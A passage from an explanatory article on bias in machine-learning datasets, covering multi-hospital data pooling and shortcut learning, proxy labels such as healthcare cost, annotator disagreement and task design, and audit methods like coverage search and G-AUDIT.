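Balancing improved 45 of the 47 harmful combinations, but only 33 of those beat training on the single hospital's data. It also worsened results in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had already helped, probably because it discarded data. Balancing makes hospital and disease unrelated across the dataset, but they can still be related among images that look alike. Suppose both a disease and one hospital's scanner make images brighter. A bright image from that hospital is less likely to show disease than an equally bright image from elsewhere, because the scanner may explain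 the brightness. The model can therefore still predict disease better by identifying the hospital.

Compton and colleagues note that Zech and colleagues (2018) found that pooling data from two hospitals raised average accuracy and AUC. Both findings can be true, because a shortcut raises the AUC on a test set that mixes hospitals with different rates of disease, as it did for the imaginary model that used only the hospital to make predictions.

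The danger is greatest when a source supplies only one outcome. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026), adding only abnormal mammograms from outside collections to a screening dataset lowered AUC on the screening images from 0.737 to 0.644 with one collection, to 0.640 with another and to 0.620 with both. Developers short of positive cases may well be tempted to add them this way.

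Losses can be much smaller when each source includes both outcomes. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 training patients from each. Adding a second hospital's patients raised AUC by 0.08 in one pairing and lowered it by 0.01 in another.

### Choosing which sources to add

Shen and colleagues used dataset identification to choose data sources. They trained a simple classifier to tell an outside hospital's records from the home hospital's, then scored the outside hospital by the average probability the classifier gave that its records came from outside. A score near 0.5 means the two hospitals' records look alike, and a score near 1 means they are easy to tell apart. Higher scores went with worse performance when a model trained at one hospital was used at the other, though the correlation was weak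 (−0.30). Differences in age, sex, race and death rates showed no significant correlation with performance.

At one hospital, training on the hospital's own data alone gave an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. But adding the three similar hospitals also cut accuracy for the worst-off group from 75% to 50%, whereas at a different hospital the same method raised it from 58% to 83%. Shen and colleagues attributed the drop to small samples, since each test set had only 400 patients.

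Developers who know exactly where they will use a model can leave out most of the available data. *DataS^3* (Hulkund, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) compared training on all the data with training on subsets that experts chose for a particular place or setting. The tasks included identifying trees, wild animals and fish. The chosen subsets did better in 18 of 20 settings, although they averaged between 4% and 20% of the data, depending on the task. Many of the gains were only one to three percentage points.

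The largest gain was for street trees in a Canadian city, where accuracy rose from 35% with 781,000 images to 86% with 70,000 local ones. Removing the types of tree that do not grow there was enough to raise accuracy to 67%, so more than half the gain came from ruling out impossible answers. Automatic methods that chose images by their resemblance to unlabelled local examples often did worse than training on all the images. The benefit therefore depends on knowing something about the place, such as which species live there.

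The case for pooling data is stronger when developers don't know where the model will be used, or have no data from there. *OSF* (2026), a study of models trained on sleep recordings, found that models trained on several sources consistently outperformed models trained on one when tested on an outside dataset, even with the same number of recordings. *REVELIO* (2025) reports 42 comparisons for models that estimate how demanding a task is for the person doing it. Training on all the sources was significantly better in 20 comparisons, and training on a single source was significantly better in two.

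In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026), models were trained on two collections of eye images and tested on a third. Their AUC was 0.048 below that of models trained on the better collection alone and 0.034 above that of models trained on the worse one. Nobody can tell which source is better without labelled examples from the target, so pooling avoided the risk of training only on the worse one. Liu and He found a similar benefit with six of their web collections. On each collection, the model trained on it had the lowest error, but a model trained on an equal mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, had the lowest average error.

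### A procedure for pooling

The following steps draw on these results and on two practical guides. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) gives recommendations for the rail, aerospace and car industries. *dashi* (2026) presents software for comparing sources of health data.

1. **Set the target.** Write down the target population and the wanted share of each group. Take a pilot sample from every source to see whether random draws can reach that mix, or whether someone must select within sources.
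2. **Document.** Record the source of every example and every change made to it. Cappi and colleagues advise keeping each source's original files in a separate place, so that developers can undo a conversion that goes wrong.
3. **Count.** Make a table of source by label, and another of source by group. Look for empty cells and for large differences in how common each label is.
4. **Harmonise.** Convert all sources to the same units, file format, resolution and label definitions. Compare examples with the same label when adjusting for differences between sources. If a disease brightens scans, hospital A's will be brighter on average because more of its patients are ill, and forcing both hospitals to the same average would erase part of the disease.
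5. **Try to identify the source.** Train a classifier to do this among examples with the same label. If it succeeds easily, the shortcut is still available, and balancing matters more.
6. **Balance.** Bring the ratio of outcomes close to equal across sources, by collecting the missing cases if the budget allows and by discarding the surplus if not. Leave out any source that has only one outcome.
7. **Compare.** Train the model with and without each added source, and report results for every combination of source and label, as well as on a source kept out of training. Keep the added source if it helps where the model will be used, and check that each combination has enough test cases to show a difference.

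## How can labels make a well-sampled dataset misleading?

A model learns from the labels it is given, so even a perfect random sample of the target population can mislead it if the labels are flawed. The labels may measure the wrong thing, or they may be wrong more often for one group than for another. When the labels are opinions, the annotators may disagree with the people whose views the labels should represent.

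### When the label measures the wrong thing

Developers often cannot observe what they want to predict, so they use a proxy, a recorded quantity that usually rises and falls with it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, similar tools score about 200 million people a year. The program calculated a risk score from a year of each patient's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

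The aim was to find the patients who most needed care, but the label was their total medical spending in the following year. This was reasonable because sicker people's care costs more on average and insurers record costs precisely. However, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including trouble reaching a clinic or taking time off work, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes.

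The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the gap did not depend only on how doctors record diagnoses.

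Suppose a white patient with four illnesses costs $10,000 a year, while a Black patient with four costs $8,000, the same as a white patient with three. A model that predicts cost perfectly will give the Black patient the same score as the white patient with three illnesses. Adding Black patients to the training data would only help a model predict their lower costs more accurately.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

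| Label | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A developer could defend any of these labels, yet the choice between them nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same sample and inputs.

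Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health among these patients would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The same fault can arise wherever labels come from an institution's past behaviour. Crime records partly reflect where police look for crime, and a supervisor's rating may reflect prejudice as well as performance. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* therefore asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. To answer that, developers need a second measure of the outcome or need for at least some people, such as the illness counts and blood tests used here.

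### When labels are less accurate for one group

A label can also measure the right thing but miss it more often in some groups. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that lung disease was disproportionately undiagnosed or underdiagnosed in Black patients. In 2023 a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society concluded that doctors should stop taking race into account when interpreting lung function tests.

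Suppose 20% of people in both group A and group B have a disease, and doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in A but only 60% of those in B. The records will show rates of 18% and 12%. As in Meng's big data paradox, more examples from B would reduce the uncertainty in the model's estimate but leave it near 12%.

Individual predictions can go wrong too. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain shadow on their X-ray have the disease, whichever group they belong to, but the records show 63% in A and 42% in B. A model that predicts the more likely outcome will classify A's patients with that shadow as ill and B's as healthy if it can distinguish the groups. If it can't, it learns a blend of the two rates, which falls below half once B supplies more than about 62% of the patients with that shadow. The model then classifies all of them as healthy, so collecting more data from B has made predictions worse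 for A and no better for B.

Errors spread evenly across the labels do less harm. If clerks flipped a tenth of all labels at random, the 70% would appear as 66%, and the model would still give the right answer.

Testing will not expose the problem if the test labels come from the same doctors. Among 1,000 people from B, 200 are ill and 120 have a diagnosis. A model that identified every sick person would appear to raise 80 false alarms in B and 20 in A. A model that reproduced the diagnoses would get a perfect score in both groups while missing 80 sick people in B. The worse model would therefore score higher, even in a disaggregated evaluation. One way to detect the missed cases is to give a definitive test to a random sample of undiagnosed people in each group. In this example, about 9% of them would turn out to be ill in B and 2% in A.

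### When annotators differ from the people they speak for

No definitive test exists for whether a comment is toxic. Suppose 80% of annotators belong to group X and 20% to group Y, and that 20% of X and 80% of Y call a particular comment toxic. Overall, 32% of annotators call it toxic (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80%). Developers commonly keep only the majority's answer, so the comment is labelled "not toxic", with no record that 80% of group Y disagreed. Adding annotators from the same pool makes that label more likely. The chance of a "toxic" majority falls from 24% with three randomly chosen annotators to 3% with 25.

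Whether the pool is representative depends on the population. If X and Y are equally large, half of the population would call the comment toxic, and the pool underrepresents that half. If Y is 20% of the population, the pool is accurate, but the majority vote removes Y's view. Developers may still want to give Y more influence than its share of the population, for example if the comment insults Y.

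Real groups rarely differ this much. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset labelled by 1,484 people chosen to match the US population in sex, age and race. For one task, 262 of them rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. After adjustment for age, gender and education, Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.3 points higher than white annotators did. People aged 60 to 64 also gave ratings about 0.3 points higher than the youngest adults did. Men and women did not differ significantly.

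These estimates are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. Each annotator rated about 50 comments, and the analysis allowed for differences between comments but not for some annotators being consistently harsher than others. As with repeated recordings of one speaker, the certainty of the estimates depends more on the number of people than on the number of ratings.

Annotators' beliefs may affect their labels more than their demographic group does. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and complete questionnaires about their attitudes. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts hostile to Black people as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), as did more conservative annotators (−0.37). The difference by race was smaller. Black annotators gave these posts an average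 rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white annotators gave them 3.59.

Sap and colleagues found no significant difference in how harshly white and Black annotators judged posts in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, although they had expected white annotators to be harsher. In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. A pool of annotators balanced by race could therefore still be unbalanced in the attitudes that affect the labels.

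Raters' professional roles can also affect labels. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The crowd's majority label differed from the label given by the company's safety experts in 34% of conversations. In most of those, the expert had called the conversation unsafe and the crowd had called it safe. A follow-up, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), found that the effects of raters' race, gender and age depended on one another and on how harmful the conversation was.

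### Why some studies find little effect

Other research finds that annotators' backgrounds explain very little of the variation in their labels. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in sexism labels. Annotators' gender and age had no significant effect, though ethnicity and region did. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports mostly small associations between annotators' backgrounds and their labels of election posts. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed three datasets, including DICES and POPQUORN, and found that no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation among people judging the same item. Overall agreement was 63–71%, and two annotators from the same group agreed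 at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

Annotators' group membership can decide a label even if it has only a small effect on individual answers. Suppose 45% of group X and 55% of an equally large group Y call a comment toxic. Group membership then explains only 1% of the variation in answers. But by majority vote, a large panel drawn from X would label the comment "not toxic", and one drawn from Y would label it "toxic". Adding annotators from the same group averages out individual quirks but not the difference between groups. The mix of annotators therefore matters most when opinion on a comment is almost evenly divided.

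Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested how an unrepresentative pool of annotators affects a trained model. They simulated a population with equal numbers of lenient and strict annotators, then trained models on 3,000 tweets labelled by pools with too many lenient annotators. The more the two types differed, the further the models' estimated probabilities of offensiveness were from the population's. The models' scores for yes-or-no answers were about the same whatever the mix of annotators.

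A simple calculation may explain this. If the two types of annotator differ from the average by 30 points in opposite directions, a pool with two lenient annotators for each strict one lowers the share who call a tweet offensive by 10 points. This changes the majority answer only for tweets that were within 10 points of half. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss the shift, but it would matter to a platform that hides every post above a chosen probability of being offensive. The simulation assumed the same gap on nearly every tweet, which is unlikely in practice.

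### Questions, screens and order

Labels also depend on how developers ask for them. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" something than when asked whether it should "allow" it. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) looked for similar effects in training data. They randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a task that involved labelling tweets for hate speech and offensive language. In each version, three annotators labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets.

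| Version of the task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

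The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is the usual design because it needs the fewest clicks. When annotators went through the whole batch twice, they found less of whatever they looked for second, perhaps because they were tired. A model trained on the single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy of 77.2% for offensive language on tweets labelled in all five ways, compared with 79.2–80.2% for models trained on the other labels. These results don't show which design gives the correct labels, because nobody has an independent answer to compare them with.

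The items an annotator has just labelled can influence the label they give the next one. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed they gave lower subjectivity scores after a run of very subjective texts. Showing each annotator the texts in a different random order, as that project did, keeps this effect from skewing the scores of the same texts every time.

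The way a task is set up can affect labels more than the annotators' background does. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), some participants completed an extra step designed to draw on their own experience before they rated harm. Their average rating was 3.12, compared with 2.78 for a control group. In the control group, people with relevant lived experience averaged 2.88 and those without it averaged 2.68. People without such experience who completed the extra step averaged 3.08, which was higher than the average for experienced people in the control group. The study had only 104 participants, and a higher rating is not necessarily more accurate.

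Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that developers can improve training data by borrowing from survey methodology. Eckman (2025) turns this into practical advice in slides from December, recommending that developers recruit many annotators from varied backgrounds, pay them adequately, write instructions that a 13-year-old could read, and test both the instructions and the screens before use. In an earlier talk, Eckman (2024) recommends keeping screenshots, training materials, the order of items and the annotators' characteristics, so that others can investigate odd patterns later.

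### What to do with disagreement

Before choosing a remedy, developers can measure agreement within and between groups. In the example where 20% of X and 80% of Y call a comment toxic, two people from the same group agree 68% of the time, and two from different groups agree 32% of the time. Two random members of the pool agree about 56% of the time, which might look like the result of careless work even though the two groups hold opposite majority views. In the datasets that Wang and colleagues analysed, agreement within groups and agreement between groups differed by 3 points or less, so most disagreement there was between individuals. This check needs several annotators from each group to label the same items, but most datasets have only three to five annotators per item in total.

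Where groups do differ, developers can recruit by quota. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and race or ethnicity, but after they removed 19 people for poor work, 49 of the remaining 104 came from the youngest of the three age groups. A quota corrects the pool's composition only for the attributes it uses, and it leaves the majority vote in place. With equal numbers from X and Y, the example comment's label would depend on chance.

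Keeping every judgement avoids this. The model learns that 32% of annotators, or 50% under the quota, called the comment toxic, and the platform has to decide openly how much objection is enough to remove it. But 32% could mean that X and Y disagree or that about a third of everyone objects. To tell which, developers must also store who gave each answer, which can raise privacy concerns. Keeping every judgement also preserves plain mistakes. Eckman mentioned the opposite approach in a 2024 talk, which is to train annotators to label uniformly. That makes more sense when the task has an agreed definition than when the aim is to record opinion.

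Jury learning lets developers choose whose judgement counts. As *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes it, a model learns to predict each annotator's label from the text, the annotator's identity and their demographic attributes. Practitioners then specify the make-up of a jury, and the system samples matching annotators and combines their predicted answers. In one example, a jury of six annotators from group X and six from group Y would rate a comment 50% toxic, while a jury with three from X and nine from Y would rate it 65% toxic. Developers make the same value judgement when they weight groups in allocation, but here anyone can see and change it.

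The method works only if a model can predict how members of a group would judge a new text. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on 147,297 labels from 2,614 people across five tasks. Including an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved the model's predictions for people whose earlier labels it had been trained on, but including an identification number for each annotator helped much more. Neither helped with new annotators. The gains from the attributes came mainly from people with a unique combination of them, which suggests that the model had mostly used the attributes to identify individuals.

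The evidence is mixed on whether annotators' attributes help predict their labels. *Modeling Human Perspectives* found that richer combinations of attributes contributed substantially to predicting toxicity labels, on a dataset where *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) had found no significant benefit from using attributes one at a time. A jury of annotators whose past labels the model has learned from is therefore better supported than one made up only of demographic descriptions.

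### Labels produced by models

Developers increasingly use language models to label data, which is cheaper but leaves open whose judgement the labels reflect. A model's answers depend on its training, so asking one model 100 times is no substitute for asking 100 people. Some developers therefore prompt the model to answer as a person of a given age, sex or race.

Wang and colleagues tested this with nine prompted models and four smaller ones that they trained for the task. Demographic information made little difference to predictions for individual annotators. Predicted averages across all of an item's annotators improved more, especially when the model first reasoned about how the person's background might affect their reaction.

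| Models | Typical error in the share calling a text offensive, without demographics | With demographics and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 44 points | 36 points |
| Trained | 35 points | 27 points |

These figures are the square roots of the average squared errors that Wang and colleagues report. An error of 27 points could reverse many majority labels. Stronger models were available in late 2026 and may do better. Some of the error also comes from the human labels, because some texts had only about nine annotators.

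According to *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), the answers models give under demographic prompting also depend heavily on how the prompt is phrased. Kern and colleagues warn that people reviewing a model's suggestions may lean on the suggested answer, so human review is not a complete safeguard.

A more promising approach uses a small number of human answers to correct the model's. Suppose a model labels 35% of 10,000 comments toxic. On a random 100 of them, it labels 30% toxic, while a human panel labels 42% toxic. Adding the 12-point difference to the original 35% gives a corrected rate of 47%. *Valid Survey Simulations* found that about 100 human responses, roughly 1% of a full survey, were enough to bring simulated survey estimates to within 5% of the truth. The method corrects an average but does not show which comments the model got wrong, so it is more useful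 for estimating a rate than for producing training labels. The panel also has to come from the right population. In a keynote, Eckman (2025) listed which population to match as an open research question.

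## How is collected data inspected for signs of bias?

Developers can check a labelled dataset for bias before training the model they intend to use. A sensible order is to compare the data with the target population, search for combinations of attributes with too few examples, compare labels and data quality between groups, and then look for attributes a model could use as shortcuts. Most of this work is counting, but the search for shortcuts also involves training small models on the images, texts or records.

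### Comparing the data with the population

Developers can compare each group's share of the dataset with its share of the target population, using a reference such as a census or a patient register. Chance alone produces small differences. If 10% of a population belongs to group B, a random sample of 1,000 people will typically miss that share by about one percentage point, so a share of 6% is unlikely to be due to chance. A sample of a million will typically miss it by only 0.03 points. With that many people, a significance test will flag differences too small to matter, so the size of the difference is a better guide.

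For attributes such as age or income, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard list measures that compare whole distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of people at or below each value. The Wasserstein distance treats the distributions as piles of earth. It is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. In this example, everyone is 30, 50 or 70 years old:

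| | Aged 30 | Aged 50 | Aged 70 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40% | 35% | 25% | | |
| First dataset | 20% | 55% | 25% | 0.20 | 4 years |
| Second dataset | 20% | 35% | 45% | 0.20 | 8 years |

Both datasets are missing half of the 30-year-olds, so the largest cumulative gap is 20 points in each. But the first has 50-year-olds in their place and the second has 70-year-olds, so the Wasserstein distance is twice as large for the second.

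Those two measures describe reflection. For coverage, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest entropy, which depends only on the sample. If the groups' shares are s₁, s₂ and so on, the entropy is:

entropy = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …)

A sample split 90/10 between two groups has an entropy of 0.33 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A 50/50 sample has 0.69 nats, the maximum for two groups. These splits match the reflecting and covering samples of 1,000 people described earlier.

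Entropy does not depend on which group is smaller or on the sample size. Nine people from A and one from B give the same 0.33 as 900 and 100, so developers should report the counts as well. *Representation Bias in Data* describes a simpler measure, the representation rate, which is the size of the smallest group divided by the size of the largest. It is 0.11 for the 90/10 sample and 1 for the 50/50 sample.

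Images and texts vary in ways that a table of groups doesn't record. Geometric diversity measures this variety by turning each example into a vector, a list of numbers that can be drawn as an arrow, and calculating the volume that the arrows span. Two arrows of length 1 span almost no area if they point nearly the same way, and an area of 1 if they are at right angles. The measure can only compare samples of the same size, because each extra arrow adds a dimension to the volume.

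*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* points out that finding bias in a whole dataset requires a good estimate of the target population. Developers often lack one, but the paper notes that they can still compare parts of the dataset with the whole. In a collection of tissue slides, for example, the make of scanner should not vary with the patients' age, although the diagnoses may. Developers can also compare the dataset before and after each exclusion, which would have revealed that the completeness filters were removing Black patients from hospital data. *Equiflow* (Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) presents free software for tracking such changes.

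### Searching for thin combinations

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, developed an automatic search for combinations of attributes that are missing or rare in a dataset. Such gaps can exist even when the dataset matches the census on each attribute separately. Each combination, called a pattern, fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the others open, as in "Hispanic and widowed, of any age and sex". A pattern is uncovered if fewer examples match it than a chosen threshold. They suggest a threshold of about 30 as a rule of thumb, and cite older survey advice of 20 to 50 for each minor subgroup.

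A dataset with too few widowed Hispanics must also have too few widowed Hispanic women. Listing every such case would make the output unreadable, so the search reports only the broadest uncovered patterns. One way to find them is as follows:

1. Start with the pattern that leaves every attribute open, which all examples match.
2. Fix one more attribute at a time and count the matches.
3. When a count falls below the threshold, stop there, because every narrower pattern must fall below it too.
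4. Report the pattern if removing any one of its conditions would bring the count back up to the threshold.

Stopping early saves a lot of computation. Fifteen yes-or-no attributes allow about 14 million patterns, but Asudeh and colleagues' programs took less than 100 seconds on samples of up to a million Airbnb listings with that many attributes. The running time still grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and Asudeh and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case.

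They also searched COMPAS, a dataset of 6,889 criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica published while investigating racial bias in risk scores. They used sex, four age bands, four racial categories and seven marital statuses, with a threshold of 10. Each value met the threshold on its own, but the search found 65 broadest uncovered patterns, 19 of which involved only two attributes. The data included only two widowed Hispanics, both of whom had offended several times, so a model could learn from them that widowed Hispanics reoffend.

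To see whether a gap matters, Asudeh and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that works through a series of simple questions, to predict reoffending from the same four attributes. It was right 76% of the time overall. They set aside 20 of the 100 Hispanic women for testing and varied how many of the other 80 the model trained on. When it trained on none of them, it was right about fewer than half of the 20. Accuracy for the 20 rose as more women were added, with the gains slowing at around 40, and overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout.

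This is weak evidence for a threshold of 30 because each woman in the test counts for five percentage points. A neural network that reads images may also need far more examples than a decision tree with four inputs.

A count also does not show how much harm a gap will do. A model trained without any women from the "other races" category was 39% accurate on those women, while one trained without any men from that category was 59% accurate on those men. Asudeh and colleagues infer that the men resembled the rest of the data more closely. That fits Alloula and colleagues' hypothesis that a model needs examples from a group mainly when that group looks different from the others.

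Someone who knows the subject has to review the list of gaps. In the COMPAS search, Asudeh and colleagues ruled out people under 20 who were not single, and patterns with an unknown marital status. A second program then looked for a small set of people to recruit. Because one person can help fill several gaps, five profiles, such as widowed Hispanics aged 20 to 40, were enough to cover all the remaining two-attribute patterns.

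### Comparing labels, missing values and quality

The next step is to tabulate, for each group and source, how often each label occurs, how many values are missing, and how good the recordings are. The table alone is not enough to determine whether a difference in label rates is real or comes from selection or uneven diagnosis.

A difference between groups may also come from the data's sources. In the earlier example, 80% of hospital A's scans and 20% of hospital B's show disease. If these rates are the same for both sexes, but 70% of the women's scans and 30% of the men's come from A, then 62% of the women's scans and 38% of the men's will show disease in the pooled data. Developers who compare the sexes within each hospital will find no difference.

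Whether a value is missing can predict the label. Suppose doctors order a blood test for 400 of 1,000 patients, mostly those they are worried about, and 30% of the tested patients die, compared with 5% of the untested. A model can learn to predict survival when the test result is missing. It would make errors at a hospital that tests everybody on admission, where a missing result might mean that the patient died before anyone could take blood.

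Software can do some of the quality checks. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (AIX-COVNET Collaboration, 2025) presents a set of tools developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries. Developers should count rejected images by group before deleting them, because the standard rule for excluding brain scans with head movement removed poorer children more often.

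### Which attributes could become shortcuts?

*SHORTKIT-ML* lists several documented shortcuts in medical images. For example, models have detected collapsed lungs from the chest drains used to treat them. In one hip-fracture dataset, which scanner was used predicted the label perfectly. Researchers usually found these shortcuts by looking at images or at the mistakes of finished models.

G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, looks for signs of bias in a dataset by giving every recorded attribute two scores. The preprint *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (ICT&Health, July 2026) reports that the journal npj Digital Medicine has published the study.

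The first score, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information between the two:

utility = H(label) − H(label, given the attribute)

H is again entropy, but of labels instead of groups. Across the two hospitals, half of the 2,000 scans show disease, so the entropy of the label is 0.69 nats. Once the hospital is known, the chance of disease is either 80% or 20%, and the entropy falls to 0.50 nats. The utility of the hospital is the difference, 0.19 nats. Drenkow and colleagues rescale utility so that 0 is the value expected by chance and 1 means that the attribute fully determines the label. On that scale the hospital scores 0.28.

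A model usually receives the image or text without the attributes, so it can use an attribute only if the input reveals it. The second score, detectability, measures this by cross-validation:

1. Divide the dataset into several parts.
2. Hold back one part, and train a network on the others to predict the attribute from the input.
3. Predict the attribute for every example in the part held back.
4. Repeat until every example has a prediction from a network that never trained on it.
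5. Calculate the mutual information between the predicted and the true values.

If no data were held back from training, a network could score well by memorising its examples. Rotating the held-back part means that the whole dataset counts towards the score. An attribute with both high utility and high detectability is a possible shortcut, because a model can detect it and gain from using it.

### When to hold the label fixed

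A network's ability to detect an attribute in the input can be a misleading sign of bias when the label affects the input. A malignant lesion looks different from a harmless one, so a network can predict any attribute that tends to accompany malignancy by recognising malignancy alone.

Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with an "invisible artifact" in *Data AUDIT*, which introduced an earlier version of the method. They assigned a made-up attribute to skin images, more often to malignant cases, without changing the images themselves. When the attribute was strongly enough associated with malignancy, networks predicted it well above chance. This apparent detectability disappeared when the researchers measured predictions only among images with the same diagnosis. Real marks remained detectable after this correction, even random noise so faint that networks recognised it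 with an AUC of only 0.71.

G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate network for each label when the label affects the input. When the input affects the label, Drenkow and colleagues train on all the labels together, because training on each label separately would create a false link. Suppose 10% of patients in a hospital have a certain disease, whether or not they have wounds, and that patients die only of wounds or of the disease. Everyone who died without wounds then had the disease, so wounds and disease are strongly related among the dead, though they are unrelated among patients as a whole. If Drenkow and colleagues cannot tell whether the label affects the input or the input affects the label, they calculate the score both ways.

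### What G-AUDIT found

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label. They left out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
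| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes of most concern describe the image rather than the patient, and Drenkow and colleagues suggest that they are proxies for the camera or the clinic. The networks could detect an image's original height and width even though every image had been cropped and resized to the same dimensions, which agrees with Saleknia and Sabokrou's finding that resizing leaves traces.

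ICT&Health describes a skin cancer dataset in which the source of the images was confounded with their labels. The images came from a clinic for high-risk patients and a general practice. The two used different cameras, and one of them regularly placed a ruler in its photographs.

Despite the zero for skin colour, the collection may still represent people with dark skin poorly, because utility only compares label rates. The score could be zero even if just 20 of 20,000 patients had dark skin, provided malignancy was as common among them as among the rest. The earlier counts would reveal that problem, which G-AUDIT would miss. The zero also applies only to this collection. In HAM10000, another set of skin images, Pavlak and colleagues ranked skin colour second among their concerns, behind the source of the data.

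The hospital notes were 5,201 short passages from Johns Hopkins in which doctors might have used stigmatising language, for instance by writing that a patient "claims" to brush their teeth. For two of the three kinds of language, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. This does not rule out race and sex as sources of bias, because some specialties were closely linked to them. All the patients in obstetrics and gynaecology were female, and about 95% of those in paediatrics were Black.

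Drenkow and colleagues used the records of 34,386 intensive care patients to predict who would die. Many of the most detectable attributes were gaps in the records. A missing temperature, for example, was easy to detect because the table had a negative number in its place. Use of a ventilator and of drugs such as dopamine was also highly detectable. Six types of model gave somewhat different detectability scores, and Drenkow and colleagues suggest using several models of varying complexity.

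### How much damage could a shortcut do?

A utility of 0.05 means little to most readers, so Drenkow and colleagues added an optional calibration that turns it into a loss of AUC:

1. Add an artificial marker that any model can detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position, an extra word or an extra column. At first, give it to all the positive cases and none of the negative ones.
2. Switch the marker on or off for a random share of the examples, which weakens its link with the label, until its utility equals that of the real attribute.
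3. Train a model for the actual task on the marked data.
4. Test it on data with the same link, and again on data where every negative case has the marker and no positive case does.
5. Take the difference between the two AUCs as the worst-case loss.

The loss in AUC at the utilities of year, height and width was about 0.2 for the skin images, and it also reached about 0.2 for some attributes in the intensive-care data. A model with an AUC of 0.9 could therefore fall to 0.7, even if the attribute is only weakly linked to the label. If half the images were malignant, a marker with a utility of 0.05 would agree with the label only about 63% of the time.

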